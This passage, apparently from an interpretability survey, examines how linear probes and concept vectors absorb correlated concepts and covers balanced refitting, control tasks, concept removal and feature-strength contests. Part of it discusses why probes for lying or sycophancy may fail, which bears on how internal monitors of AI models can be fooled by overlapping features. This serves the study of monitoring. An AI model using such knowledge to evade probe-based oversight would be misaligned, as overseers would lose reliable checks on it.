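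These accuracies alone do not isolate the second cause, because a concept model's output layer learns from the same correlated labels as the layers below it. The problem might have been in the output layer alone, with the lower layers still distinguishing the shapes. But in the torus–icosphere experiment, accuracy on the *sphere* also fell, to 82%, although spheres were not correlated with anything, and a skewed output layer cannot explain that. The likelier explanation, which the researchers also give, is that the sphere and icosphere normally share visual features, and the network did not develop these properly once it could predict icospheres from tori. When they trained a separate network for each shape, accuracy on the sphere returned to 99.5%, while accuracy on the icosphere stayed at 43%.

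Changing the network's training improved accuracy on the icosphere, as long as some images contained only one of the two shapes. At a correlation of 0.94, giving those images 14 times the weight raised accuracy from 72% to 81%.

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained image networks on objects whose shape and colour each predicted the label perfectly, then trained linear probes to read each property from the frozen activations of inner layers. The probes read colour almost perfectly but shape much less accurately, and in some layers less accurately than in an untrained network. The trained networks relied more on whichever property had been easier to read before training. In a second experiment with artificial inputs, a network relied more on an easy feature that matched the label 80% of the time than on a harder one that matched it 90% of the time.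 Probes could reliably recover the harder feature only when the network used it, and nonlinear probes did little better.

However, a linear probe can fail even when the activations encode the concept. In an example from Shi and colleagues, two rare, independent features share one dimension, one as +1 and the other as −1. A ReLU decoder recovers both almost perfectly because they rarely occur together, but no linear readout can explain more than half of either feature's variance.

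### How often terms occur together in pretraining

In language models, the training data can also determine whether a linear representation forms at all. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied 25 kinds of fact, such as which instrument a musician plays. For each kind, they fitted a single linear map from the activation for the subject ("Miles Davis") to the activation that produces the answer ("trumpet"). They then used the map to edit the subject's activation and tested whether the model gave the new answer they had chosen, such as "guitar".

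The success rate of these edits correlated at 0.82 with how often subject and answer had appeared together in the training text, compared with 0.66 for the frequency of the subject alone and 0.59 for the answer alone. The edits typically succeeded more than 90% of the time once a relation's subject-answer pairs had appeared together an average of about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for the smaller OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, for which the researchers had checkpoints from throughout training, it made little difference whether a relation reached that count early or late. Below the threshold, a model can answer correctly without representing the relation in this form. OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, but the edits worked only 44% of the time for this relation, whose pairs had appeared together about 21 times on average.

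"Co-occurrence" here means a raw count of two terms in the same stretch of text, not the gap δ between two labels. The researchers also left out looser associations, such as the one between pilots and men. Their result is therefore only indirect evidence about probes for neckties or lies, but it suggests that rare concepts may lack a clean linear direction for any probe to find. It would help to infer the co-occurrences in a model's unpublished training data from the model itself. Merullo and colleagues tried this and could estimate the frequency of single terms to within a factor of ten about 70% of the time, but their estimates for pairs were barely better than guessing the average.

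### A study that may mix the two causes

*Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement* (Singh, 2026), a student workshop paper, compared the directions of two probes while a network was learning a correlation. Singh fine-tuned two small language models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and planted a shortcut by putting negative reviews all in capitals and positive ones all in lower case in a chosen share of the training examples. As that share rose from 0 to 99%, Llama's accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 93% to 49%, and Gemma's from 92% to 60%.

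At every tenth of the training run, Singh fitted one probe for sentiment and one for the shortcut, and measured entanglement as the absolute cosine similarity of their weight vectors. The paper plots this similarity only over the course of training at 99% prevalence, so it does not show how the similarity changes as the shortcut becomes more common. In the deeper layers, the similarity was about 0.26 to 0.28 for Llama and 0.31 to 0.34 for Gemma. For a second shortcut, a speaker label in front of each review, the similarity stayed below about 0.15, and accuracy fell less than with the first.

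The probe sets may have been skewed as well. For the film reviews, Singh used 100 examples, described as balanced with a "50/50 shortcut mix", but the paper mentions no positive reviews in capitals. If half the reviews had the shortcut in its usual form and half were unaltered, half of the negatives were in capitals and none of the positives were. That gives the sentiment probe a δ of 0.5, which is enough to tilt it towards capitals even if the network's directions for sentiment and capitals are perpendicular. The skew would have been the same for both shortcuts and at every stage of training, so it cannot by itself explain why the cosine was higher for capitals. But if the network represents capitals more strongly than speaker labels, the skewed probe set would produce that difference even with no overlap between the underlying directions.

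Taking the absolute value of the cosine causes another problem. When *u·v* = 0.5, the two directions that each read one concept without the other, *u* − 0.5*v* and *v* − 0.5*u*, have a cosine of −0.5, so the measure would be 0.5 for two probes that separate the concepts perfectly. The measure also did not closely track the accuracy gap between examples with and without the shortcut in a third test, on whether one sentence follows from another, with word overlap as the shortcut. Llama's cosines were in about the same range as for the speaker label, roughly 0.1 to 0.15, but the accuracy gap was half as large.

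Singh also added a training penalty on the alignment of the two directions. Accuracy without the shortcut rose by exactly 10.0 percentage points for both models, with the capitals shortcut and with the word-overlap shortcut. Identical gains across models and tasks are unusual, so this result needs replication.

### Refitting on balanced cells

A researcher can separate the two causes by refitting both probes on balanced cells and checking how much of the overlap remains. The table gives the cosine between the difference-in-means probes for A and B in the additive model, for the skewed set (450, 50, 50 and 450 examples) and the balanced set (250 examples per cell).

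| Directions in the network | Skewed probe set | Balanced probe set |
|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular | 0.98 | 0 |
| *u·v* = 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.5 |
| Identical | 1 | 1 |

The three networks are almost indistinguishable on the skewed probe set. Balancing that set removes the similarity caused by its skew, so any similarity that remains comes from the network or from a third concept that the cells still do not control.

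If the concepts interact, each balanced probe also contains half of the interaction vector, which makes the probes more alike than *u* and *v* are. The researcher can avoid this by estimating *u* as mean(A only) − mean(neither) and *v* as mean(B only) − mean(neither). The two estimates should use different "neither" examples, because shared examples add the same noise to both, which also raises the cosine. With 768 dimensions, noise of 0.3 and the same 250 "neither" examples in both estimates, two perpendicular directions would appear to have a cosine of about 0.18.

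After measuring the angle, researchers should test whether a classifier fitted on the balanced cells can tell new examples with only A from new examples with only B. If it can, the network distinguishes the concepts and the original probe measured them poorly. If its AUROC stays near 0.5, no choice of examples is likely to produce a good linear probe at that layer.

Work on image classifiers that rely on misleading cues, such as the background of a photograph, suggests that the first outcome is common. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) froze such networks and refitted only the last layer on held-out examples with balanced groups. Even networks that had relied heavily on the misleading cue often represented the intended feature well. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) used the same refit to compare training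 methods, and found that methods designed to raise accuracy on the worst-performing group mostly improved the weighting in the last layer, not the features beneath it. However, *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) applied the refit to medical data and found that it can raise worst-group accuracy while the classifier remains susceptible to the misleading cue.

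Researchers who can retrain the network can also do the opposite, keeping the probe set fixed and changing the network's training data. In *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) did this for two concepts, snakes and a type of visual texture boundary. When they removed up to 10,000 of the training images that had contributed most to each concept and retrained the network, the probes were as accurate as before. However, they chose the images by their influence on the concept, regardless of what else appeared in them, and they compared only the probes' accuracy, not their directions. A direct test of the second cause would add or remove images in the minority cells and measure how the angle between two concepts' directions changed.

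## What high probe accuracy shows when concepts overlap

Researchers usually judge a probe by its accuracy on held-out examples. If the accuracy is high, they often conclude that the layer represents the concept, and therefore that the probe's weight vector is the concept's direction. Both conclusions can be wrong when the concept overlaps with another. Klein gives the example of opinions about food and about service. If the two usually agree, a probe for praise of the service can score well by detecting praise of the food, and researchers couldn't tell this from its accuracy.

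*Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) reports that probes for language learners' proficiency were accurate on new texts from the collections they were trained on, but less accurate on texts from other collections. The suggested reason is that the probes had picked up correlates of proficiency, such as a text's language and topic.

### An accurate probe for an absent concept

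Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, tested whether high probe accuracy shows that a network represents a concept. They trained the language model RoBERTa to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, using sentence pairs from the MultiNLI dataset. Contradictions often contain negation words such as "no" and "never", so negation was the overlapping concept. To get a network that ignored negation, they trained it only on pairs without these words. They then froze the network and trained linear probes for negation on sets that differed in κ (the same measure as Klein's ρ), the share of examples on which the labels "contradiction" and "negation" agree.

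At κ = 0.5, where the labels are unrelated, the probe was right about 50% of the time, which is chance. Its accuracy rose with κ, although the network had not changed, because the probe was relying on contradiction, which the network did represent. A perfect contradiction detector matches the negation label on a fraction κ of the examples, so at κ = 0.9 it would look like a negation probe with 90% accuracy.

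RoBERTa may still represent negation after training on pairs without negation words, because its original training included many examples of it. The chance-level score on the balanced set is better evidence that a linear probe could not find negation. In another experiment, where the activations did contain the concept, the probe scored about 94.5% at κ = 0.5 and higher as κ rose, so the overlap made the concept look more clearly represented than it was.

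### Why a perfect feature does not keep others out

Even if the layer does represent the concept, the probe's direction can include something else. Kumar and colleagues prove this under conditions that favour the probe:

- Separate numbers in the activation encode the concept and the main task (here, detecting contradictions), and the network stays frozen.
- The concept's own numbers are enough for a linear probe to classify every training example correctly.
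- The activations are centred on zero, and the probe is a max-margin classifier, which places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples.

The lemma concerns the training examples nearest the boundary of the best probe that uses only the concept's numbers. If the main-task numbers also separate these few examples by concept label, a max-margin probe trained on the full activations will give the main-task numbers some weight, even though they cannot improve accuracy, which is already 100% without them.

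We can see this in an invented example where one number in the activation measures "necktie" and another measures "man". The probe set includes men with clear neckties and men with faint ones, but the few women in neckties all wear clear ones. The photographs without neckties have the same values with the signs reversed. The last two columns give each photograph's distance from the boundary.

| Photograph | Necktie number | Man number | Probe using only the necktie number | Probe with equal weights |
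|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man, clear necktie | 3 | 1 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Man, faint necktie | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Woman, clear necktie | 3 | −1 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| Woman, faint necktie (not in the probe set) | 1 | −1 | 1.0 | 0 |

Both probes classify the whole probe set correctly. The nearest training photograph is 1.0 from the first probe's boundary and 1.4 from the second's. No direction gives a larger distance than 1.4, so the second is the max-margin probe, and it weights "man" as heavily as "necktie". A woman in a faint necktie falls exactly on its boundary, and if her necktie were any fainter, the probe would miss it.

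The proof works by rotating the clean probe slightly. If we turn the first probe's direction by 10 degrees towards "man", the weight on neckties falls by 1.5%, while the weight on "man" rises from 0 to 0.17. The distance from the boundary to the men in faint neckties increases from 1.0 to 1.16. For small angles, the loss in necktie weight grows with the square of the angle, while the gain in "man" weight grows in proportion to the angle, so a small enough turn always increases the margin. Photographs further from the boundary may move closer to it, but they do not become the nearest.

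The lemma is relevant to logistic regression with little or no penalty on its weights, which approaches the max-margin direction on separable data. It doesn't cover difference-in-means probes, classifiers with a strong weight penalty, or data that no linear probe can separate perfectly. It also doesn't give the size of the extra weight.

The lemma's condition also depends only on the hardest training examples. If we added a woman in a faint necktie to the probe set, the max-margin probe would use the necktie number alone. Kumar and colleagues prove that the condition is both necessary and sufficient when a single number encodes the concept. A few hard examples in the minority cells may therefore help a max-margin probe more than many easy ones, and making the cells equal in size may not help if the minority cells contain only easy examples.

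### The spuriousness score

To measure how much a classifier relies on the other concept, Kumar and colleagues propose a spuriousness score:

ψ = |1 − (accuracy in the minority cells) / (accuracy of a clean classifier in the minority cells)|

The clean classifier is trained on examples that all share one value of the other label. For neckties, these could be photographs of men only, where sex cannot help predict neckties. In the earlier worked example, the difference-in-means probe was right on 60% of the minority cells and the probe along *u* on 95%, which gives the difference-in-means probe a score of 0.37. The linear discriminant's score is 0.14.

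Kumar and colleagues checked the score on artificial sentences, where they could change the concept directly and measure how much a classifier's prediction moved. The two measures correlated at 0.83 and 0.95 in two versions of the data with different amounts of label noise. However, the score depends on how well its clean classifier works. If a necktie shifts activations differently on women, a probe trained only on men will also do badly on women, which makes the denominator too small and the score too low.

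### Removing a concept with a tilted probe

Researchers also use probes to delete concepts from activations, for example to stop a classifier from using a person's gender. In iterative null-space projection, they train a linear probe for the concept, scale its weight vector *w* to length 1, and replace each activation *h* with *h* − (*w·h*)*w*. The new activation has no component along *w*. They then train another probe on the new activations and repeat the process until no linear probe can predict the concept.

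If *w* is tilted, each step also removes part of the other concept and mixes the two. Suppose we remove neckties from the invented photographs with the equal-weights probe. The man number becomes half the difference between the old man number and the old necktie number. For a man in a clearly visible necktie this is (1 − 3)/2 = −1, so a classifier that uses only the man number now classifies him as a woman. The removal has made the classifier's output depend on neckties, which it didn't before.

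Kumar and colleagues ran the procedure on classifiers that they had trained to ignore the concept, so a correct removal would have changed nothing. On artificial text, accuracy on the main task eventually fell to chance at every value of κ, and fell faster when κ was higher. At every value except 0.5, it also fell to chance on MultiNLI and below 60% on two collections of tweets, where the concepts were the author's gender and race. Accuracy dropped similarly when they retrained the main classifier after every step.

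Stopping the removal early can also make the main classifier more sensitive to the concept. On the artificial text with κ = 0.8, by the time the classifier's accuracy began to drop, changing the concept moved its predicted probability by about 25%, more than before the removal. Kumar and colleagues found related failures in adversarial removal, which trains a network to do its main task and defeat a probe at the same time.

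These results undermine a common test of whether a network uses a concept. In amnesic probing, researchers remove the concept by null-space projection and take a drop in accuracy as evidence that the network used it. That test would have counted the classifiers that ignored the concept as using it.

Newer methods remove the concept in one step. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) explains that no linear classifier can detect a concept once its label has zero covariance with the activations. For a yes-or-no concept, removing one direction, the difference in means, is enough. This avoids the repeated damage, but on skewed data that direction is still *u* + δ*v*.

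Their method, SPLICE, removes the same direction while preserving the covariance between the activations and the main-task label, which can help when the rest of the network stays fixed. But they prove that if a researcher refits an unpenalised linear classifier afterwards, every projection that removes the same directions leads to the same predictions. The directions removed, and so the overlap in the data, therefore determine what the refitted classifier loses.

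### Probes trained without the concept

In *Probing the Probes*, the researchers deliberately built misaligned probes. For the concept "horse", they first trained an ordinary probe on 50 images with horses and 50 without. They applied it to more images without horses until they had 50 that it wrongly classified as containing one. They then trained a second probe entirely on horse-free images, with those 50 as positive examples and ordinary ones as negatives. Finally, they tested how well both probes detected horses in the same held-out images.

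In the image network ResNet-50, ordinary probes for 148 kinds of object averaged 81% accuracy, and the misaligned ones averaged 74%. Their directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 for the ordinary CAVs of sinks and toilets. The researchers conclude that much of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from features that merely accompany the object.

The selection step weakens that conclusion. The second probe's positives are images that the first probe scored highly, so the two directions would be similar whatever the first probe measured. In the additive model, even a probe that matches the horse direction exactly makes mistakes, because noise sometimes pushes an activation along that direction. A difference-in-means probe trained on those mistakes would recover the horse direction. The 74% result shows that a probe can detect a concept without training on examples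 of it, but not which features the ordinary probe uses.

In a more direct test from the same study, the researchers replaced the backgrounds of the test images with random ones and called the resulting accuracy "hard accuracy". They also propose a segmentation score, which is the share of positive evidence for the concept that comes from the part of the image containing the object. The table gives both measures for three kinds of probe, including one trained to match the object's outline.

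| Probe | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 83% | 55% | 0.16 |
| Difference in means | 80% | 54% | 0.14 |
| Trained on object outlines | 63% | 59% | 0.23 |

With new backgrounds, the first two probes did little better than chance. Visualisations were consistent with this, as the classifier for "car" responded to roads and vegetation, and the one for "building" often responded to the upper corners of the image, where there might be sky. But the altered images may also have lowered accuracy because they were unfamiliar to the network, since even the probe trained on outlines reached only 59%.

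The third proposed metric, augmentation robustness, is less informative. It measures how little a probe's output changes, relative to the total change in the activation, when the researchers flip an image, remove its colour, add noise or change its background. Every probe scored above 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, but in a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction would also score close to 1, because almost any change in the activation is nearly perpendicular to it.

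### When a CAV counts as entangled

Nicolson and colleagues define a CAV for concept A as entangled with concept B if it gives every example with B a higher score than every example without B. This means that A's CAV would detect B with an AUROC of exactly 1. Few real pairs of concepts would meet this strict definition, so in practice the researchers compare whole distributions of scores, along with the cosine similarities between CAVs.

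In networks trained on coloured shapes, the "red" CAV gave similar scores to images of triangles and to random images when colour and shape were independent in the training data. It gave triangles higher scores than random images when triangles were the only red shapes, or when red and triangle always occurred together.

This test does not distinguish the effects of the network's training data from those of the probe set. In the version where only triangles could be red, every positive example for "red" was also a triangle. The test images of triangles also included more red shapes than the random images did, so even a CAV that responded only to red would have scored them somewhat higher. Testing on triangles that are not red would remove this second problem.

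An entangled CAV can lead to wrong explanations of a network. Kim and colleagues' TCAV score is the share of a class's images for which a small step along the CAV raises the network's output for that class. For the class "striped triangles", "red" had a high TCAV score when triangles were the only red shapes, though colour is irrelevant to the class. The network correctly classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles, so it was probably not relying on red.

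Nicolson and colleagues also found that a more accurate CAV can be harder to interpret. They trained CAVs for features that dermatologists look for in skin lesions, such as regular and irregular blood vessels. Accuracy was only 50 to 65% when the negatives were random images, and rose to between 60 and 75% when they were images labelled as lacking the feature. But with the labelled negatives, CAVs with opposite meanings were often the most similar. The CAVs for regular and irregular vessels may both have detected visible vessels, since the negatives for both had none.

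### Control tasks

A well-known check from Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) tests whether a probe reads a property from the activations or learns the task by itself, which is a separate problem from overlap between concepts. For a part-of-speech probe, Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same 45 categories and kept that label wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

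On the first layer of the language model ELMo, a linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The two probes were almost equally accurate on parts of speech, but the neural network could have achieved much of its accuracy by memorising words. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unlike natural language, because a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one label in the control.

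Control tasks do not show whether a probe has learned a correlated concept instead of the target, because random labels are unrelated to both. Suppose a necktie probe responds to men rather than neckties. It would do reasonably well on the real labels and badly on random ones, so its selectivity would be high. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, states that high selectivity indicates that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property", which is too strong a conclusion when concepts overlap.

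A more careful shuffle can solve this for a known concept. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Transplants of states from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe might only have learned position. The control therefore shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, which preserved the link between position and success but removed any other link between the states and success. All 50 probes had a higher AUROC than their controls, by an average of 0.28 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

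For neckties, the same control would shuffle the labels among the men and, separately, among the women. A probe trained on the shuffled labels could learn only to recognise men, which gives an AUROC of up to 0.81 on the invented photographs. A necktie probe would need a higher AUROC to show that it detects anything more, and even then it might also detect "man".

When researchers cannot name the overlapping concept, they can use a stronger baseline. *Excess Separability* (2026) probes for signs that a model has seen a benchmark's questions before. It compares its probe with random labels and with the best classifier it can build from surface differences between the two sets of questions.

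### Scoring every cell and every concept

The most direct check is to measure the probe's accuracy in each cell, which does not take much data. With 50 examples in a minority cell, a measured accuracy of 60% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, small enough to distinguish it from 95%. With only two women in neckties, the measured accuracy would be almost uninformative.

A badly placed threshold can also lower accuracy in one cell, even if the probe's direction is right. Researchers can rule this out by computing the AUROC between the two minority cells (only A and only B), because AUROC does not depend on a threshold. In the earlier worked example, this AUROC is only 0.64 for the difference-in-means probe, compared with 0.99 for a probe along *u*. Comparing examples with and without A while B is present would not reveal the difference-in-means probe's tilt, because its AUROC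 there is still 0.97.

With more than two concepts, it helps to score every probe on every concept. The table below gives these scores, as AUROCs, for difference-in-means probes in the additive model. A and B overlap in the probe set as in the worked example, with δ = 0.8. C is a third concept, equally strong and unrelated to A or B. The test set has the same number of examples of every combination.

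| | Detecting A | Detecting B | Detecting C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe for A | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Probe for B | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| Probe for C | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.99 |

If each probe reliably detected its own concept and no other, the values would be near 1 on the diagonal and 0.5 everywhere else. Here the probes for A and B each detect the other's concept nearly as well as their own.

The test set must have balanced cells for this to work. On a test set as skewed as the probe set, the probe for A would have an AUROC of 0.99 for A and 0.98 for B. But a probe along *u*, which ignores B, would have an AUROC of 0.89 for B because examples with A usually have B too. If balancing all the cells is impractical, researchers can measure how well the probe for A detects B using only examples without A. The probe for A then has an AUROC of 0.93 for B, and the probe along *u* has an AUROC of 0.50.

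These checks cover only concepts that someone has labelled, and they don't show whether the network uses a direction, which requires steering. They also need test examples in which the usual correlation is absent or reversed, and some lie probes fail on such examples. If the data has no examples of the less common combinations of concepts, neither check can show which concept the probe has learned.

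## Which concept a probe learns when two almost always occur together

Suppose a probe set contains only men in neckties and women without them. A rule that detects neckties would classify every example correctly, as would a rule that detects men and many mixtures of the two. The labels therefore don't determine which concept the probe learns, and more photographs from the same two groups would not help. The probe's output for a woman in a necktie depends on how the researcher fits the probe and on the geometry of the activations.

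### Complete overlap

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) defines near-optimal classifiers as those whose average loss on the data is below a small number ε. If every cow in a dataset stands on grass and every camel on sand, an animal classifier and a background classifier are both near-optimal. One labeled image of a cow in a desert is enough to tell them apart. The paper's real example is a collection of chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already have a thin drain in the chest. A classifier trained on these X-rays can learn to detect the drain, and then it does worse on patients who have not yet been treated.

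Their method trains one network with two output heads. Both heads must fit the labelled data, but a penalty pushes their predictions on a separate, unlabelled set towards statistical independence. The researcher then labels a few examples on which the heads disagree most and keeps the more accurate head. On a version of Waterbirds with only the two majority cells, its worst-group accuracy was 82%, compared with 35% for an ordinary ensemble of two networks. With 4 extra labels, it also outperformed two fine-tuning methods that used 128.

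The same procedure should work for a pair of probes if the unlabelled set contains some examples in which one concept occurs without the other, and if the researcher can label them. Without such examples, we can only predict which concept the probe will detect.

### Why the larger activation shift wins

With complete overlap, δ is 1. In the additive model, the difference-in-means probe is therefore *u* + *v*, and its midway threshold lies at half the squared length of *u* + *v* above the baseline's score. An example with only A scores *u*·(*u* + *v*) above the baseline. Subtracting the threshold gives

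score of only A = ‖*u*‖² + *u·v* − ½(‖*u*‖² + 2*u·v* + ‖*v*‖²) = ½(‖*u*‖² − ‖*v*‖²)

where ‖*u*‖ is the length of *u*. The score of an example with only B is the same number with the opposite sign. The *u·v* terms cancel, so the angle between the concepts makes no difference. The probe follows whichever concept shifts the activation further.

If *u* has length 1, *v* has length 2 and the two are perpendicular, the scores relative to the threshold are:

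| Example contains | Score | Probe's label |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2.5 | positive |
| Only A | −1.5 | negative |
| Only B | 1.5 | positive |
| Neither | −2.5 | negative |

This is a probe for B, whatever the researcher calls it.

The linear discriminant gives the same result if the noise is equal in all directions, because B no longer varies within a class. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) explains that logistic regression adjusts its direction to reduce interference from a feature that varies independently of the label. When the two concepts overlap completely, B does not vary independently of the label, so logistic regression makes no such adjustment.

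The estimators can disagree when the noise is unequal. Suppose its standard deviation is 0.3 along *u* and 0.9 along *v*. The discriminant divides each squared length by the noise variance, which gives 1/0.09 = 11.1 for A and 4/0.81 = 4.9 for B. It therefore follows A, while the difference in means follows B. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* extends the range between these two estimators beyond the difference in means. There, the probe's direction turns towards whichever direction the activations vary along most, regardless of the labels.

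Noise also explains a result that seems to contradict the derivation. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a model can extract it). They made one of two artificial features more available by multiplying its values, in some experiments by 64. Networks with a nonlinear hidden layer relied more on the amplified feature, even when it predicted the label 85% of the time and the other feature 90%. Linear models showed little of this bias. But the multiplication increased the feature's scatter within each class as much as the difference between the classes, so the feature was no easier to separate from noise. An unpenalised linear classifier can undo such a change by using a smaller weight. Doing so has no benefit when a concept produces a larger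 shift against the same background noise. A strongly penalised probe would favour the larger shift whether or not the noise grew with it.

### One strength number per feature

An August 2026 study tested which of two co-occurring features a classifier learns, using 37 features of text, including language, tone, the presence of computer code, and lying. In one experiment, the researchers trained classifiers to separate Spanish passages containing code from English prose, then tested them on Spanish prose and English code. They did this for 663 pairs of features and also trained on the opposite combination for each pair (here, Spanish prose against English code), for 1,326 comparisons in all. A language model wrote the passages, using the same topics for both classes, and another model checked that each passage had the intended features.

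Most experiments used the small language model Qwen3-1.7B. The researchers compared a linear probe on its activations, averaged over all the tokens in a passage, with a fine-tuned version of the whole model. In each of the two unseen cells, they measured the classifier's log-odds for the label matching one feature rather than the other, then averaged the two results. The log-odds are in nats, and 5 nats correspond to odds of about 150 to 1. Averaging cancels the effect of an interaction between the features, which the additive model leaves out, because the interaction moves the scores in both cells towards the same label, and that label matches a different feature in each cell.

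The researchers then gave each feature a single number, its strength, so that the difference between two strengths predicts the result of their contest, much as chess ratings do. When they left out one pair at a time and fitted the strengths to the rest, the strengths predicted the winner of the missing pair in 96.5% of cases for probes and 92.4% for fine-tuned models. This shows that the ranking is consistent, but not that researchers could predict the strength of a new feature, because both features in the missing pair also appeared in many other pairs. For probes, the derivation above suggests predicting a new feature's strength from the size of the mean activation difference that it causes when the other feature is balanced. Strength closely tracked this measure in the features tested.

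Language and leetspeak (replacing letters with digits, as in "l33t") were among the strongest features. They affect nearly every word, so they cause a large shift in the average activation. Lying, harmful advice, sycophancy and a writer's references to being an AI were among the weakest. The rank of harmful advice varied in the middle layers, but the other three stayed near the bottom throughout. On a subset of 100 pairs, the probes' ranking was almost the same in four other language models, with rank correlations of 0.98 to 0.99.

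Exaggerating the losing feature, for example by making every sentence false, had little effect on the probe. Its result moved towards that feature by only 0.22 nats on average, and the winner changed in one of 663 contests. Fine-tuned models moved by 3.7 nats, enough to change the winner in 58% of the close contests. In one example, a classifier grouped a calm passage claiming that underground clockwork engines drive ocean tides with calm, truthful passages.

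These results are a reason for caution about lie detection, but they don't show that a probe cannot detect lies. The model only read false statements that another model had written, so the experiments did not test whether its activations change when it lies. The probe was also a strongly regularised logistic regression on averaged activations, which is close to a difference in means. An estimator that adjusts for covariance might rank the features differently. Such adjustments greatly improved the truthfulness probes that Sadeghi and Becker tested.

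### Naming the intended concept

A researcher might try to settle the ambiguity by telling the model which feature to look for. In the feature-strength study, this usually shifted a fine-tuned model's answers towards the named feature. In a larger model with 27 billion parameters, it worked even for lying. The instruction came before the passage and could have influenced how the model processed it, but the model's activations on the passage hardly changed, and the probe barely shifted towards the named feature.

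Other work fits this pattern. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) gave language models ambiguous examples in a prompt and found that simple written explanations could steer the models towards one feature. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested methods that extract answers from a model without labels, or with labels only for easy examples. Most of these methods followed the most salient feature, regardless of which feature the prompt asked for.

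The second study also suggests that a feature's strength depends on the setting. Sycophancy was apparently a strong feature in a set of maths problems, where adding a sycophancy cue lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. When the added feature was grammatical tense, most methods stayed within 2 points of their original accuracy. The two studies' results may differ because they put sycophancy into the text in different ways and used different methods to detect it.

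Fine-tuned models are less predictable in other respects. The model learned mood when it was trained to distinguish confident, happy passages from hedged, sad ones, but it learned confidence when the moods were swapped. Swapping the moods almost never changed which concept a probe learned, as the additive model predicts, because reversing *v* does not change its length. When two features were about equally strong, around 40% of fine-tuning runs produced a model that gave the same label to nearly every passage.

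A person chose the study's experiments and wrote the report, but AI systems did most of the other work, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The researchers think it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, but they put the chance that the overall story is correct at around 80%. They are most concerned about the process that generated the passages.

### A few counterexamples

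Real overlaps are usually not quite complete. With balanced labels, equal numbers in the two minority cells and perpendicular directions, the additive model gives a simple condition. The difference-in-means probe gets the minority cells right on average only if

‖*u*‖² > δ‖*v*‖².

If *v* is twice as long as *u*, δ must be below 0.25, so counterexamples must make up more than 37.5% of the probe set. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2023) derives a similar comparison for neural networks early in training. In its analysis, a misleading feature increasingly determines the network's output if the feature's squared length times its surplus of examples in one class over the other far exceeds the intended feature's squared length times the size of the class. When the classes are equal in size, this condition is δ‖*v*‖² ≫ ‖*u*‖².

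Both conditions depend on the proportions of the cells, not on the number of examples. But when the feature-strength researchers added counterexamples labelled by the weaker feature, the effect depended on the number of counterexamples rather than their fraction, for both probes and fine-tuned models. A likely reason is that examples a logistic regression already classifies with confidence have little effect on its weights. Another thousand passages of Spanish code would then barely change the fit, while twenty misclassified passages of Spanish prose would continue to affect it. If so, the study's probe behaved less like a difference in means once its training data included counterexamples.

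The fraction can still matter when the intended feature is noisy. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) simulated models large enough to fit every training example. These models relied on the misleading feature and memorised the minority examples only when the minority was a small fraction of the data. A model that relies on the intended feature has to memorise every example in which noise makes that feature indicate the wrong label, while a model that relies on the misleading feature has to memorise mainly the minority. Enlarging the majority adds more of these noisy examples but no minority examples, so the misleading feature becomes the one that requires less memorisation. The feature-strength passages were written to show each feature clearly, so they probably contained few noisy examples.

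In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa on sentences in which a grammatical feature and a superficial one always agreed, then replaced a small share with counterexamples. In one task, the sentences with an irregular past-tense verb were also the ones in title case. The standard RoBERTa, trained on about 30 billion words, adopted the grammatical rule with only 10 counterexamples in 10,000 sentences. Versions trained on 100 million or 1 billion words needed 100, and a version trained on 1 million words never adopted it reliably. Most of the smaller models could learn the grammatical features from unambiguous labels, so a model may represent a feature well and still not prefer it. Because the total number of sentences was fixed, the experiment cannot show whether the number of counterexamples matters or their fraction of the data.

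### Adding a third cell

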